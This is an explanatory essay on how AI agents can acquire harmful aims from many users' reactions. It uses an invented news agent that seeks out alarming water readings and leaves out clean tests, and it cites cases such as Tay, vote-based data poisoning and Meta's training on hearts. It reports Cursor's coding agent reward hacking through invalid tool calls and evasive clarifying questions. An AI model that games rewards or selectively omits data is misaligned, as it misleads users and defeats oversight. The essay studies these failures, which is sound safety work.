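# AI agents that acquire harmful aims from the crowds that steer them

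## How people's reactions change what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that takes actions over many steps instead of only answering questions. Many agents work in front of an audience that rates what they do, replies to it, shares it, pays for it or ignores it, and those reactions can alter what the agents do next. Crowd steering is a lasting change in what an agent pursues, produced by many people's reactions together, that none of those people controls or intends. The worry is that this change can be harmful even when nobody in the crowd has done anything wrong.

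In an invented example, a small news company runs an agent called Riverwatch. It fetches the readings that water utilities publish, writes posts about them for 40,000 followers, answers replies and asks the utilities for comment. The company wants residents to be well informed. Every week it uses the followers' likes and shares to adjust the model, and the agent also keeps notes on which posts did well. A post saying that nitrate is within the legal limit gets 30 likes. A post saying that nitrate is within the limit but has risen three weeks running gets 200, mostly from parents who reasonably want to know. The agent models the next month's posts on that one, and again the slightly more worrying ones do slightly better. By autumn it checks the stations most likely to give a bad reading, leaves out repeat tests that come back clean, and asks residents to write in about their stomach complaints.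 Families stop drinking water that is safe. When the company moves the agent to air quality, it looks for frightening readings there too, although no follower has yet reacted to a post on that topic.

No follower asked for an agent that pursues alarm, and neither did the company. The move to air quality is the important detail. It separates an agent that repeats what went down well from an agent that seeks out alarm wherever its operator puts it. (The operator is whoever deploys an agent and decides what it can do and whose reactions reach it. The developer is whoever trains the underlying model. Sometimes one company is both.)

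### The parts of an agent

The core of an agent is its model, which is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of connected nodes in which each weight is the strength of one connection. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples. After that, they normally stay the same until the developer trains the model further, and everyone who uses the same version of the model uses the same weights.

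The software around a language model lets it act. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems designed to pursue goals, often set by a user in ordinary language, using tools such as a web browser, a computer interface and a memory. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines an agent more briefly as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads text and produces an instruction, the software carries it out, and the result comes back as more text for the model to read.

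The model's context is everything it reads on each pass. This includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, search results and, for an agent on a social network, other people's posts. A change in context alters the model's behaviour but not its weights. Context has a limited size, so agents that run for a long time need to store information elsewhere. Anthropic describes agents that write notes outside the context and read them back later, which is what memory usually means for an agent. A note has no effect until the model reads it again. Anthropic also describes compaction, in which the model summarises a context that is nearly full and carries on from the summary. By Friday, the model might therefore have reduced a thousand replies it read on Monday to one line in its own words.

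Reward is a number used in training to score what the model produces. The training procedure changes the weights so that outputs with high scores become more likely. The agent isn't given anything, and the term implies nothing about feelings. Since people cannot score every output by hand, developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs people would prefer. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the technique, that a reward model learns from human preferences between pieces of text and can then score any new text. He calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Likes were also a proxy in the Riverwatch example. The company wanted residents to be informed but measured their approval, and the two probably looked much the same for the first few weeks.

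### Two routes from a crowd to an agent

A crowd can change what an agent does through the agent's weights, when a developer or operator trains it on people's reactions, or through its context, when the agent reads or remembers people's words and reactions. The two routes differ in how fast they work, whom they affect and how hard they are to undo.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about an update that made ChatGPT too eager to please, says that the company rewards answers for being correct, helpful and safe, and also for being liked by users. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape the model's behaviour. The developer therefore controls how much a crowd can influence the model, and the people giving the ratings cannot see how much weight their ratings carry.

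This route used to be slow. In the same post, OpenAI counted five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year. Updates can now be much more frequent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on users' responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from real use, converts users' responses into reward, adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. It can release a new version every five hours. Its measurements have included whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Users don't have to press a rating button to provide this information, and they may not know that they are training the agent.

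Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make progress. In a batch that large, one person's reaction has almost no effect, but averaging preserves what a great many reactions have in common, including a tendency that each person has only slightly.

A change to the weights affects everyone who uses the new version, including people who never reacted to anything. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, distinguishes changes to the model's original weights from changes stored in a small add-on set of weights. An operator could train an add-on for one agent without changing the other agents built on that model.

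The blunt way to undo such a change is to go back to an earlier version. OpenAI did this with the GPT-4o update, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. The night before it began, the company edited the system prompt, which softened the behaviour faster. A rollback only works if the developer knows which earlier version was sound. It also discards whatever else the model has learned since that version, which is a much larger loss after a year of slow drift than after a few days.

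Developers can try to remove a bad influence and keep the rest, which researchers call machine unlearning, but this is hard. According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the term, points out that stopping a model from saying something is different from removing the influence of the data behind it. In the classical definition, unlearning succeeds when the model resembles one that never trained on the unwanted data. Crowd steering makes this harder because the definition starts from a particular set of data to remove, and Riverwatch has no such set. Each like was unobjectionable, and if the company deleted any thousand of them, the rest would still steer the agent in the same direction.

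A reply in the model's context can change its next post within seconds, because no training is needed. Whether the effect lasts depends on what the agent stores. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the manual for an agent that keeps a job and a memory over time, the Bot saves what it judges worth keeping without asking first. This memory remains if the user resets the conversation.

This route affects anyone who deals with an agent that reads the text. For a personal assistant, that may be one person. Anthropic's *How is a multiplayer agent different from traditional AI tools?* describes agents that have their own identity and memory and can share context across a team. xAI's Team Bot can learn things for a whole team, but its owner or a manager has to approve what it learns from teammates. An agent that reads replies from strangers on a public network can have a far larger audience and nobody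 to approve what it learns. The effect is still limited to that agent and whatever shares its memory, so another company's agent running on identical weights is unaffected.

If an agent stores what it picks up from people's reactions as text, its operator can in principle undo the effect by deleting that text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes text memory as visible and editable, whereas memory held in a model's weights is, according to *Learning to Remember* (2026), often less transparent and harder to edit safely. But the text tends to exist in several places. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. To remove a single remembered fact, a user has to check the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. The general tone of ten thousand replies isn't stored as an entry that someone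 can find and delete, so an operator may have to wipe the whole memory or change how the agent interprets what the public writes. xAI did the latter in July 2025, when it removed code that, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, had altered how its chatbot interpreted users' posts.

The two routes also overlap. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models when the user has left that setting on, so text that began as context can later shape a model's weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) proposes moving recurring or widely shared knowledge out of an agent's text memory and into its weights. Riverwatch used both routes from the start. Its notes shaped its posts, and the likes those posts drew were used to train the model. Deleting the notes would leave the trained weights in place, and if the old weights were restored,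 the agent would still read its notes every morning on how well alarming posts work.

### The argument in five premises

The evidence so far shows that people's reactions can change what an agent does, but not that crowds give agents harmful aims. The argument that crowd steering is a risk in its own right needs five further claims, three about the agent and two about the people and institutions around it.

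1. Many people's feedback can change what an agent pursues. Feedback here means any reaction that alters the agent's later behaviour, whether someone gives it on purpose or the operator infers it from a user who stays or leaves. The routes supply the means, but developers mix crowd feedback with other signals, and those might be enough to hold an agent in place. The premise is false if agents exposed to very different crowds go on pursuing the same things.

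2. Contributions that are harmless one by one can add up to a harmful result. This is what separates the case from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants inputs so that training on them changes the model as the attacker wishes. Averaging is one way it could happen, since it cancels what people disagree about and keeps a slight lean that they share. If removing a few recognisably bad contributions always removed the harm, the premise would fail and a good filter would solve the problem.

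3. The result can be a lasting aim and not only a bad output. An aim is a disposition to bring about some outcome that holds across situations and guides the agent's choice of means. Bengio and colleagues list a related training failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data and then carries it over wrongly to new data. This is probably the hardest premise to establish, because an alarming post on its own is just as good evidence of a writing style. It is refuted if the harmful behaviour reliably disappears once the reactions stop or the task changes.

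4. No contributor is a misuser, and it is unclear who must answer. Misuse requires intent, and a parent who shares a post about nitrate has no intent to harm anyone. The company that chose to train on likes is an obvious candidate for blame, and so perhaps is the developer who sold it a model that bends so easily, but each of them can point to the other and to the crowd. Two findings would sink this premise: that real cases trace back to someone who meant harm, or that existing moral or legal rules already pick out the responsible party without much strain.

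5. Present testing, monitoring and risk frameworks are poorly placed to catch it. Much testing examines a version before its release, and the crowd does its work afterwards. Cursor does test each new version of its agent for significant regressions, so speed alone is no obstacle. But a check of each version against the one before can pass a hundred small steps in the same direction, and a change in memory produces no new version to check. Frameworks have a different trouble. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and Riverwatch has no malicious user and no component that broke. Evidence that ordinary tests or monitoring catch this kind of drift before it does damage would refute the premise.

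The whole argument depends on the first premise. If the fourth and fifth were both false, agents could still go wrong in this way, but someone would clearly be responsible, or a test would catch the problem in time. If only the third is false, the harm is still real, but an operator can treat it like any other product fault and correct the outputs as they appear. An agent with an aim is harder to correct this way, because it can pursue the aim through tools and tasks that the crowd never saw and so never rewarded.

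## What counts as steering by a crowd, and what does not

Riverwatch is a simple case because every follower in the story means well. Real crowds also contain pranksters, campaigners and people who want to do harm. A change in an agent counts as crowd steering if many people contributed to it, no one person's contribution was enough to cause it, no contributor intended or controlled the harm, and the change outlasts the exchange that caused it.

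The number of people matters because a handful can talk to one another, see what they are doing to the agent and stop, which forty thousand followers can't do. No exact number turns a group into a crowd, but people who act on common instructions count as one contributor, and so does one person with a hundred accounts. Otherwise anyone could make a private plan look like the work of a crowd by recruiting people to carry it out.

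If one person's input is enough to steer an agent, an operator can find and block that person, and the rest of the crowd is irrelevant. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) describes a Coca-Cola bot that retweeted messages from fans. The publisher Gawker Media got it to retweet passages from *Mein Kampf* without help from other fans. Whether one person's input is enough has to be judged by everything that person contributes, since a single vote almost never changes a model but one person can cast hundreds.

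The condition about intent separates crowd steering from misuse and data poisoning. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) says that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment, because the system does what its ill-meaning user wants. In data poisoning, the attacker also gets the result they wanted, although *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that the attacker can be an organised group. Riverwatch's followers, however, got a result that none of them wanted. The condition must also cover control, because a person can direct a crowd without meaning any harm. If a celebrity could turn Riverwatch towards or away from alarm with one message to a million fans, the celebrity would be steering it, rather than the crowd.

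To count as steering, a change in behaviour has to last, because a model always responds to what it has just read. A chatbot that turns rude in a rude conversation and is polite in the next one has only reacted to its context. A practical test is whether someone who wasn't part of the crowd later encounters the changed behaviour. A lasting change of tone would also pass this test, so persistence alone doesn't show that the agent has acquired an aim.

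### Requests, planted claims, campaigns and paid raters

Harmful requests from a very large crowd can still be ordinary misuse. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began flooding the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the nine days before. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition and estimated just over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children.

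Each of those requests was enough to produce its own image, and the person who made it wanted that image. If one requester had stayed away, only that person's images would be missing. With Riverwatch, the loss of any one follower changes nothing. The requests also needed no lasting change in Grok, which simply did what each person asked. These were many separate acts of misuse. The case would be harder to classify if xAI had trained Grok on the attention the images drew, and Grok had begun to sexualise photographs unasked. Even then, it would probably still not meet the condition on intent, because many of the people whose reactions trained Grok would have wanted images of that kind.

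One person can also influence a model considerably with an ordinary user's tools. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who could choose prompts and vote on answers but not write the answers. The user voted for answers that contained a planted claim. The researchers then trained a small open model on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback.

When a tenth of the 2,000 training examples were planted, the model chose false statements about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. It also wrote code with a planted security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. False claims were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. At ordinary volumes, the model reverted to its answers from before training, and in a preliminary run with half of 10,000 examples planted, it produced the false claims in only 16% of answers.

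Hillel and colleagues call the changes durable. The planted material appeared in answers to people who had not used the attacker's prompts, so it outlasted the exchange in which it was planted. But the researchers tested the models right after training, so their tests don't show whether the changes would survive further rounds of ordinary feedback.

This is data poisoning, because one contributor intended the result and could produce it alone. It is still relevant to crowd steering because it shows that votes can change what a model asserts as well as its tone. Training also doesn't take into account why people voted, so the same votes from people who sincerely believed in the animal would have had the same effect on the model.

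An organised vote campaign has many participants but one plan, so it counts as one contributor. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, to simulate rigged voting. In the simulation, a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank. Such votes change only the ranking, but if a developer trained a model on them, that would be data poisoning by a group.

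Drivers for the delivery company DoorDash ran a campaign called #DeclineNow, in which they refused low-paid orders together so that the company's algorithm would raise the price. This was not crowd steering, because the drivers intended the result. An unwanted side effect would not be crowd steering either, since it would come from a joint decision that they could call off. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) credits Hardt and colleagues (2023) with formalising how even a small coordinated group can steer a learning system in its own favour. Such groups don't have to be malicious. According to *Sync or Sink* (2025), these methods are useful when the people who supply data and those who train on it have different goals, though malicious groups could use them too.

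A crowd can also change an operator's decision about an agent without changing what the agent pursues. When OpenAI moved to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested, and within days the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying users would keep it (Fortune, 2026).

Paid raters are harder to classify. Benhammou (2025), in *Beyond the prompt*, notes that OpenAI used feedback from 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. If raters apply written guidelines faithfully, the developer is in effect the only contributor, and a bad result comes from the developer's bad design. But some of the contractors' work called for value judgements, which their beliefs and backgrounds could influence. If most raters share a leaning that the guidelines don't mention, the model can learn it without anyone having decided that it should. That part of the result could count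 as crowd steering. Forty people are a small crowd, though, and a developer knows who they are, can question them and can rewrite the guidelines.

### Tay, and how much bad intent a crowd can contain

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Sixteen hours later, Microsoft took the chatbot offline because of its racist and abusive posts. In its first statement, which Ingram quotes, the company said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". Within days, it blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" in an apology reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

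Some of the users were organised. According to Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, a post about Tay on the message board 4chan drew 315 replies, and users there shared screenshots of what they had got it to say. A report in the AI Incident Database says the post encouraged people to flood Tay with racist and misogynistic language. But Tay posted more than 93,000 tweets, and many other people were talking to it. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) attribute what happened to "a group of organized users and a platform-specific culture".

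Many of the nastiest posts were copies, since Tay would repeat whatever a user told it to repeat, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Those posts were misuse, because a single user could deliberately produce one, and they are no evidence that Tay had learned anything. Others came unprompted. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". If Tay had picked that up from earlier conversations, they had a lasting effect on it. But we can't tell from one strange sentence whether it came from the 4chan users, from other people or from the material Microsoft used before release. Tay is therefore mostly a case of misuse, though some of its behaviour might be the result of crowd steering. Neff and Nagy studied how people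 talked about Tay, and did not measure how much each group had contributed to its behaviour.

Most real crowds will be mixed in this way, so it matters how many ill-meaning people a crowd can contain before "misuse" becomes the better word. Suppose that Riverwatch drifts towards alarm whenever alarming posts beat calm ones by more than 100 likes. Twenty of its followers sell water filters and like every alarming post in order to frighten people into buying one. If the other followers already give alarming posts a lead of 170, the sellers raise it to 190, but Riverwatch would have drifted without them. If the others give alarming posts a lead of only 90, the sellers raise it to 110 and cause the drift.

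The sellers are one follower in 2,000 in both cases, so their share of the crowd doesn't distinguish the two. A better test is whether the harm would have happened without the people who meant it. It would have if the other followers' lead was 170, so that case is crowd steering that includes some ineffective misuse. With a lead of 90 it would not have happened, and misuse is the better term, even though the sellers also needed everyone else. The first case would still be crowd steering if there were 150 sellers supplying nearly half of the total lead, because the other followers' 170 would be enough without them.

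A rule that required a majority of bad actors would miss serious attacks. In one test by Hillel and colleagues, adding 100 planted examples to 10,000 ordinary ones (about 1% of the data) raised the rate at which the model chose false financial news from 34% to 73%. The absolute number of planted examples mattered more than their proportion. The researchers suggest this is because planted examples all push the model in the same direction, whereas ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and doesn't cancel them out.

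Operators will rarely be able to apply the test exactly. They would have to retrain the agent without the suspect reactions, and a filter seller's like looks the same as a worried parent's. Removing the sellers' likes could also understate their influence, if their replies had frightened parents into liking posts they would otherwise have ignored.

### Neighbouring names

Of the cases other researchers have named, Benhammou's "user-induced misalignment" is probably the closest to this one. Benhammou also coins "user influence" for the ways users affect models, including through feedback used in training, and recognises that many users don't know they are doing this. But the framework also covers people who deliberately use AI to spread disinformation. It also sets aside a problem central to crowd steering, the problem of many hands, on the grounds that it isn't relevant to individual users.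 This is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes how a system rewarded by user ratings can learn to satisfy attitudes that don't serve the users' best interests. This is part of the mechanism, though the paper doesn't give it a separate name. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) uses "emergent misalignment" for what happens when models compete for an audience. Its experiments had two agents compete for a simulated audience of 20 personas, whereas Riverwatch went wrong without a rival.

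In two other studies, the crowd consists of AI agents. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studies social influence among interacting AI systems. *MoltNet* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that agents' posts matched their stated personas less well after the agents received many upvotes. That resembles what happened to Riverwatch, but it doesn't show that human audiences have the same effect.

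### Whether the operator chose the result

A sceptic could say that nothing counts as steering by a crowd, because operators choose whether to listen to one. The company behind Riverwatch decided to train on likes, so on this view whatever resulted was the company's doing, and talk of a crowd only hides this.

The company chose to train Riverwatch on likes, but that doesn't mean it chose the result. In spring it could not have said what the agent would be looking for by autumn, because that depended on what the followers turned out to like. If they had preferred thorough posts to worrying ones, the same training would have made the agent more thorough. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a similar case, in which OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and got flattery it had not chosen.

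Microsoft's experience supports the same conclusion, since it got very different results from two similar chatbots. It based Tay on the technology behind XiaoIce, a chatbot with 20 million registered users, mainly on Chinese social networks. Neff and Nagy report that functionally similar code was "by all accounts" better behaved there. The comparison is rough because the Chinese networks were less public and the code was not identical.

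An operator can still be to blame for a result it didn't choose. Critics blamed Microsoft, for example, for releasing Tay on a network known for harassment. An operator can also adopt a result that began with the crowd. If the company had noticed in June that Riverwatch was seeking out frightening readings, and had continued the training because subscriptions were rising, that behavior would have been the company's own policy from then on.

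## Steering by ratings and other training signals

Riverwatch's followers could change its weights only because the company fed their likes into training. To test the first premise, that many people's feedback can change what an agent pursues, we need to know how companies use that feedback in training. Meta has published an unusually full account of this for a chatbot it trained on heart reactions, and Cursor has published one for its coding agent.

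### From a tap to a changed model

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta used those hearts in training. First, the software stores a reaction together with the conversation that led to it. Such records can be large. For example, when a developer presses thumbs-down on OpenAI's test page, the company offers to collect the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

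Meta preferred hearts to other signals partly because people who gave them tended to come back. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of their first-day messages had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, since people who enjoy a product probably both praise it and return to it.

Meta then labelled each message 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so nearly all the zeros mean only that the user didn't react. The user may have been bored, satisfied or unaware that hearts existed. Meta built a set of a million conversations, 100,000 of them with a heart, to have enough positive examples for training.

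Other products infer the label from what people do. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain illustrate this with a simplified reward for Cursor's autocomplete tool, which handles over 400 million requests a day. The tool gets 0.75 when a user accepts its suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. Training therefore pushes the tool to show a suggestion only when there is at least a one in four chance of the user accepting it. The tool learns from users' choices, but the company sets this threshold by choosing the three reward values.

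Meta then trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Hearts clustered in conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. But the reward model can score any answer to anyone, so it extends the influence of the few people who react.

The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style.

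The developer combines this score with other rewards and uses them to update the chatbot. Meta's chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. This took roughly 10,000 rounds of 128 prompts each, with a penalty that kept the weights from moving too far from their starting values. Finally, the developer releases the new version, often first to a random group of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of users who still have the old version. The company can log reactions to the new version for training the next one.

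### How the mixture can reverse a ranking

The simplest way to combine several rewards is to add them up:

R = w1·helpfulness + w2·safety + w3·user approval

R is the total reward, and each w is a weight the developer chooses. Suppose Riverwatch drafts two posts about the same nitrate reading. The calm one scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for approval. The worrying one scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With w1 at 0.7 and w2 at 0.3, the totals depend on w3 as follows.

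| Approval weight (w3) | Calm post | Worrying post |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

When w3 is 0.3, the worrying post ranks first, although neither the posts nor the followers' tastes have changed. The calm post leads by 0.17 before approval is added, but the worrying post scores 0.6 higher on approval, so the ranking flips when w3 passes 0.17 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.28.

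Keeping w3 small is reassuring for these two posts, but not in general. An agent can write many posts that are about equally helpful and safe, and among those even a tiny approval weight favors the one that people like best. Through such choices, the agent could drift a long way without ever writing a post that scores poorly on the other two rewards.

A published weight also doesn't show how much approval counts, because that depends on how widely the scores vary. If approval scores ran only from 0.02 to 0.03, a weight of 0.3 could change R by no more than 0.003. Meta's mixture differed slightly from the formula because it applied each reward to a separate set of prompts. The weights therefore set how strongly each reward influenced the shared model, and the rewards were not traded off within a single answer.

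### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the approval weight, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. They then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
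| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongly refused requests in tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from about 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 1% to 19% for the smaller rise and 19% to 37% for the larger. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. The larger rise would still be statistically significant if the intervals were much wider, but the smaller one might not be.

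The most visible change was in tone. Both optimised versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers hardly changed in length. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

Safety got slightly worse in both optimised versions. One likely reason is that users seldom give a heart to a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. The team tried to filter such cases out of the training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Judging by the violation rates, it didn't fully do so. Still, tripling the approval weight did not raise violations further, so part of the difference may be noise. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as maintained, which is fair for the middle version but generous for the version whose helpfulness score fell by 16%.

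People often gave a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and training produced more of them. When one user greeted the chatbot, an optimised version answered that it had been nice chatting. When another user typed gibberish, the most optimised version said goodbye repeatedly. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

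This comes close to a real case of crowd steering. The hearts came from about 100,000 conversations, and no single one could have mattered much. Nobody who put a heart on a goodbye was asking the chatbot to cut other people off. Because Meta assigned users at random and changed only the approval weight, we can be fairly confident that the approval reward caused the change. However, the harm was slight, and saying goodbye too often falls far short of pursuing an aim.

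Han and colleagues suggest rewarding approval only when an answer also scores high for helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. That would stop farewells in the middle of a conversation, but not alarming posts that the helpfulness model also rates highly. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that a developer can see which reaction reinforces a strange habit and reward that reaction less.

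### A coding agent trained on its users

Cursor's Composer model is a full agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported the effects of training version 1.5 on users' live reactions. In A/B tests, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but the process can repeat several times a day. The first two results measure the same kinds of reaction that Cursor uses for training, so they show that users were happier with the code, but not whether the code was better.

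Training also produced two kinds of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as broken commands to open a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could not lower Composer's reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

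In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it hadn't written could not count against it. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with an edit began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

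Both habits came from gaps in how Cursor converted reactions into reward. The crowd didn't really cause them, since no user preferred broken commands. But Meta's goodbyes came from something users really did. A company can close a gap in its scoring once it finds one, but a tendency that users share will remain even after the scoring is correct. The Cursor cases also show that reward from live use can change when an agent acts and which tasks it avoids, as well as how it talks.

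Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users want working software and complain when they don't get it, so each attempted hack becomes in effect "a bug report". This argument has some merit, because someone whose program has stopped running will usually say so, and at present Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour.

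But users expose only the faults they notice and dislike. If Composer writes code that runs well but has a hidden security flaw, the user keeps it, and training that rewards surviving edits rewards the flawed code. People can also like a fault they notice, as many did with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Riverwatch has both problems, since its followers can't see the clean tests it leaves out and they like the resulting posts. Even in the example of the clarifying questions, Cursor credits its monitoring and not complaints from users. Jackson and colleagues are right that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, but it is hard to design a reward that does.

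Longer tasks will probably make this problem worse. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours and to get rarer but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. A user who sees only the result has less chance to object to how the agent produced it.

### How much reactions count beside other rewards

Most training of coding agents relies on automatic checks. *Train What You Deploy* (September 2026) called training on outcomes that tests or graders certify "the dominant recipe" for such agents. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that the vast majority of agent training uses purpose-built checks. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks to train Composer 2.5 as it did for Composer 2.

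These checks limit a crowd's influence on a coding agent, because a program that fails its tests gets no reward however much people like it. They help less with an agent like Riverwatch, because no automatic test can determine whether a post leaves residents well informed. Its developer would have to rely on human raters, AI graders or the audience.

The Qwen team also tested how much users' reactions can improve an agent. It collected 125,528 sessions in which the company's senior engineers worked with a coding assistant, and had an AI grader judge from each reply whether the engineer was satisfied. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20% were negative and 3.5% were positive, since satisfied people mostly ask for the next thing. The team then trained a model to make the approved stretches of work more likely and the rejected ones less likely. On a private test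 of software repairs, this model solved 28.1% of the tasks, compared with 14.8% for a model trained on the same sessions without regard to the reactions. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 54.2% to 59.8%.

This is good evidence that reactions can steer an agent toward useful behavior. The engineers were experts, and more than half of their complaints were about errors in carrying out the task. Hearts on a chatbot's messages, by contrast, mostly reflect how someone feels at the end of a conversation. Where a crowd steers an agent seems to depend heavily on what its members can judge and what prompts them to react.

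*The Verification Horizon* nevertheless warns against using such reactions to train a reward model and then optimising against it at scale. It argues that users want too many different things for one model to capture, and that a stronger agent will exploit whatever the reward model gets wrong. The Qwen team instead trained directly on the labelled conversations. This removes one approximation, the reward model, but the labels still depend on how the AI grader interpreted each reply.

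Another group at Meta reached a similar conclusion about social chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward came mainly from trained annotators' preferences. The team also built models to predict users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a further message within ten minutes, but found these predictions too easy to exploit as a direct reward. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and not when the model asked a useful question early on. The team used predicted reactions only to help rank candidate answers for the training data.

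However, the crowd could also steer the model through Meta's tests of new versions. Meta tried each one on randomly chosen users for a week and measured how many engaged with it and how much. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, with the amount of engagement rising by up to 19.4%. A developer who keeps the versions that hold people's attention lets the crowd select among them, and would do so even if w3 were zero. This steering is slow, with eight choices in about nine months, but each choice keeps or rejects all of the model's behavior at once, including habits that nobody thought to score.

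OpenAI is the largest developer known to train on users' ratings, and the weight it gives them is the hardest to judge. In 2025 it said it would heavily weight users' long-term satisfaction, but its list of rewarded signals includes no numbers. Of these companies' accounts, only the one by Han and colleagues states a weight for approval, and it describes an experiment from 2025. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say how much a like counts in late 2026.

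A reward with a narrow purpose can have wide effects. In 2026 OpenAI traced its models' unusually frequent mentions of goblins to a reward connected with "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March, but GPT-5.5, which never offered it, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. A reward based on users' reactions, which this one was not, would also change weights that all users share, and could spread a habit well beyond the people who first encouraged it.

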